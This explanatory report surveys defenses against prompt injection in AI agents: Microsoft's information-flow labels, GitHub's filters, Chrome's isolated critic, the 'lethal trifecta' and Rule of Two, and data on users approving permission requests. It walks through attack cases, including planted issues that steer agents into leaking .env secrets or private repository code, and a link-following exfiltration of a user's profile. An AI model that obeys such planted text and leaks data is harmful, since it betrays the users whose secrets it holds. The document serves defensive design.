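| Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | Labels, policies, variables and a quarantined model | Experimental; developers turn it on |
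| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent | Labels and policies for some GitHub tools | Experimental; behind a feature flag |
| GitHub's tool server | Labels on files and issues | Off unless a developer requests it |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside a repository | A filter based on who wrote the content | On by default for public repositories |
| Google's agent in Chrome | A checking model that doesn't see web pages | Part of the agent |
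| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | A classifier that reviews tool calls | On by default for individual and Team plans |
| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests | Optional |

### One call through Microsoft's Agent Framework

Agent Framework has included a version of FIDES since May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains it with an agent that sorts issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on a software project. The agent can read issues and files, post comments and change files. An attacker files an issue that looks routine but ends with an instruction to read `.env`, a file of secrets, and post its contents as a comment. Suppose the model obeys:

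| Tool call | Label on the result | Conversation afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| `read_file(".env")` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| `post_comment` | None | Unchanged | Blocked, because the conversation is private and comments are public |

The developer supplies everything the program needs for this decision. The code for `read_issue` labels each issue as untrusted, and as public if the repository is public. The definition of `post_comment` limits the tool to public data. Before each call, the program compares the tool's limits with the conversation's label. If they conflict, it returns an error or asks the user, depending on the settings. It can also just record the conflict, so the developer can see what a policy would block before enforcing it.

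`post_comment` has no rule against untrusted text, so the attacker could still make the agent post a phishing link under the project's name until the agent reads something private. `write_file` has such a rule, so the program would refuse to change a file after the agent reads the issue.

In this example, the main model reads the attacker's text. By default, the framework instead puts untrusted results in variables, and the agent sends questions about them to a quarantined model. The developer has to supply that model, and Microsoft suggests a cheap one. According to the documentation, the feature works only in Python so far.

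Microsoft's two accounts differ on what happens when a developer forgets to label a tool. According to the May announcement, the program treats the tool's results as trusted and public, but according to the documentation, it treats them as untrusted and public. The documented default is safer against hijacking, but neither default protects secrets. If an unlabelled tool returned salary records, the program would treat them as public and let the agent post them.

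### Labels for GitHub's tools and everyone else's

Many agents reach outside services through tool servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how labels and policies can travel in the protocol's metadata fields, which older programs ignore. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server. When a developer requests them, the server labels everything in a public repository untrusted and public, while a private repository's contents count as trusted and private.

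These labels do not block anything by themselves. The code package that defines them, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), relies on a separate service to enforce them. Copilot CLI can enforce them if the user starts it with the flag `FIDES_IFC`, but it has policies for only some of GitHub's tools and none for other servers.

Microsoft has released a gateway for servers that don't supply labels. It sits between the agent and the server. Someone must describe the structure of each tool's output, write a Python function that works out the labels on its results, and write or choose a policy. A quicker method uses descriptions that many tools already have. The program could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system, allow a tool that reads from the open web only if its arguments are public, and ask the user before any destructive call. This method relies on the server's developer to describe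 the tools correctly.

### A public issue that asks for private code

In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub's server. In Microsoft's version, an outsider opens an issue in a company's public repository and asks for information from a private one, `contoso/core`, to appear in a comment. An employee's agent with access to both repositories handles the issue. Once the agent has read the issue and the private code, its conversation counts as both untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it from posting publicly. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish without interruption.

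But the labels are coarse. Text that an employee copied from a stranger's email into a private repository counts as trusted. All private repositories also share one label, so a policy based on that label can't detect code moving between private repositories that have different readers.

A similar leak appeared in GitHub Agentic Workflows in July 2026. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security found. The vulnerable workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue, replied in a comment, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. According to SecurityWeek, attackers could hide instructions in an issue on any public repository of an organisation that also had private ones.

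The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the researchers believe no code fix exists. There may be none for the model's tendency to follow instructions in the issue, but a confidentiality rule could still block the public comment. The rule would also block harmless comments from any workflow that had read both a stranger's issue and private code.

GitHub had already isolated these agents in other ways. Its *Under the hood* (2026) describes running each agent in a separate container with a firewall around it, but acknowledges that a hijacked agent could put secrets in public issues and comments. That data would leave through GitHub itself, which the agent needs to reach.

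Agentic Workflows also filter what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter ranks content by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has approved it. According to GitHub, the default setting on public repositories hides issues written by outsiders. GitHub (2025) added a similar option to its tool server. But a workflow that sorts outsiders' issues can't use the default, so its maintainers have to lower the threshold, which lets an attacker's text in. GitHub Next adds that the system records which data came from private repositories but doesn't yet stop that data from leaving.

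### The reply to Marco

Labels can also prevent a leak when nobody is attacking. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written out of curiosity. After the agent reads both emails, the people who may read its reply are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

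So the program won't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on the email, the result would be {Alex, Marco}, and the program could send the reply automatically.

Even if the agent wrote only that the figures weren't ready to share, the program would still have to ask, because the label covers everything the agent has read.

The outcome also depends on the order of a policy's checks. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, its workplace chat program, first allows any message from a trusted conversation. Otherwise, it fetches the list of channel members and allows the message if all of them may read the content. If some may not, the program asks the user. Suppose an email agent used the same policy and kept both emails in variables. Its planner's conversation would stay trusted, so the first check would allow the agent to send the sales figures to Marco. The same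 gap let Bob's document go to a false address. To close it, the policy would have to check whether the recipients may read the content even when the conversation is trusted.

Agent Framework's built-in labels can't represent this case because they have three confidentiality levels and no lists of readers. The gateway does support such lists for selected tools in Microsoft's mail and chat servers.

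### Chrome's isolated checker

In the compartmentalized design, the planner never sees untrusted text. Google's agent in Chrome instead isolates the model that checks the planner's actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planner that reads web pages and chooses actions from them, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or vetoes each action. The Critic sees only metadata about the action, so a web page can't plant instructions in its prompt directly. Parker says the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this arrangement.

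The planner is still as exposed as any centralized agent, and a hijacked planner chooses the actions that the Critic reviews. If the user asked to send Bob a document, an email to a false address could appear to match the request. The Critic also gives the planner feedback after a veto, so a hijacked planner can try again.

Chrome also limits where the agent can go. For each task, a component that receives no page content selects the relevant sites. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but the first release tracked only the second. Ordinary code restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an invented address could carry stolen data.

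Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to pause before purchases and messages. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) confirms that the Critic is part of Chrome's auto browse feature and that the browser requires approval for high-stakes actions such as payments. Neither Google source reports how many attacks the Critic stops or how often users have to approve an action.

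### Removing one ingredient

A developer can keep one model in charge and still limit what it has access to. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that removing any one of three ingredients (private data, untrusted content and external communication) prevents data theft. GitHub's server supplied all three, since an agent could use it to read strangers' issues, open private repositories and create public pull requests. His warning is mainly for people who combine tools from different makers, because no single maker can see that the combination is dangerous.

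External communication is usually the easiest ingredient to remove. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing network requests without relying on a model's judgement. The mode became available to ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026. Planted text can still distort an answer. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk, because it disables some useful features.

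An outgoing channel is easy to overlook. Claude's tool for fetching web pages refused addresses that the model had made up, but it would follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to find their user's profile letter by letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links that Claude followed. Anthropic then closed the gap in July 2026.

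Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Its three properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Changing state includes actions such as deleting files or making payments. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. Meta's examples include a hypothetical email assistant:

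| Property that the developer limits | The email assistant | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads email only from trusted senders | An internal coding agent filters its data by author |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Runs in a test environment | A research agent uses a browser with no logged-in accounts |
| Changing state and communicating | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | A travel agent asks before booking or paying |

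An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. In some cases it can change which of the three it has partway through a session. For example, it might search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) credited the Rule of Two with covering more than data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that such an agent should have no access to any important system. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

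Sending Bob his document requires all three properties, so under Meta's rule a person has to approve the email. Starting a new session helps only if the untrusted text is not carried into it. If the first session takes the address from the notes and passes it to the second, the second receives the attacker's address.

The compartmentalized design divides these properties between the planner and the quarantined model, but the program as a whole still has all three.

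### Who keeps the labels and policies up to date

GitHub's filter leaves much of this work to project maintainers. They choose a threshold for each workflow. For example, they might let only merged code through to an agent that reviews code, and set a lower threshold for an agent that sorts issues. They can also list trusted and blocked users, and mark individual issues as approved. If an optional feature is turned on, a maintainer's thumbs-up or heart on a comment counts as approval, so a maintainer who only meant to say thanks could let a stranger's text through the filter. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter treats whatever the attacker writes as approved.

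Maintainers have to notice when the filter hides something useful. GitHub records every item the filter removes so that they can adjust the threshold. Private repositories have no filter until someone sets one.

Rules also become outdated when tools change. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to name an owner for every tool, because a connector that could only read may gain the ability to write after an update. It recommends blocking new actions until the owner has reviewed them. The owner should also test tools in combination, since a tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends messages may each be harmless alone but not together. OpenAI also warns that employees may turn to agents with less oversight if controls get in the way of legitimate work.

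None of these sources measures how many hours this setup takes. The work grows with the number of tools, since Microsoft's gateway needs an output description, a labelling function and a policy for each one. A company with a few stable tools can do this once and revise it occasionally, but a person who connects a new service every week is unlikely to do it.

### What people do with approval requests

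Nearly all of these products fall back on asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point turned off the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

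Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Testers, early in a session | About 17% |
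| Testers, after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

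Because of these results, Anthropic replaced most approval requests with the classifier, starting on 14 August. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts it could recognise a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step for running a project's tests.

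Microsoft argues that information-flow control offers a different answer to approval fatigue, because labels let the program handle safe actions alone and ask the user only about the cases that matter, such as sharing information with someone who couldn't see it before. The request can also explain the problem. Alex would learn that the reply draws on an email Marco never received, whereas an ordinary request might show only that the agent wants to send an email.

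A benchmark supports the first half of this argument. In the AgentDojo tests by Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES needed less than half as many approvals as an agent that asked before every consequential action. Microsoft says its labels reduce human intervention but gives no figures from its products.

Evidence that people answer the remaining questions better is much weaker. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to some kinds of question. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, which suggests that fewer requests would help. Even early on, though, testers approved about five out of six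 dangerous commands.

A better explanation might improve on that, and OpenAI recommends showing approvers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Current products don't always do this. Microsoft describes Agent Framework's requests as coarse, since they name the tool and the label that caused the conflict but little else. The sample policy for Teams identifies unauthorised readers only by their account IDs, so Alex would have to recognise Marco from a string of letters and numbers. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals but didn't test the people who gave them, and Anthropic's testers saw ordinary permission requests without labels, so neither study shows whether Alex would stop the email.
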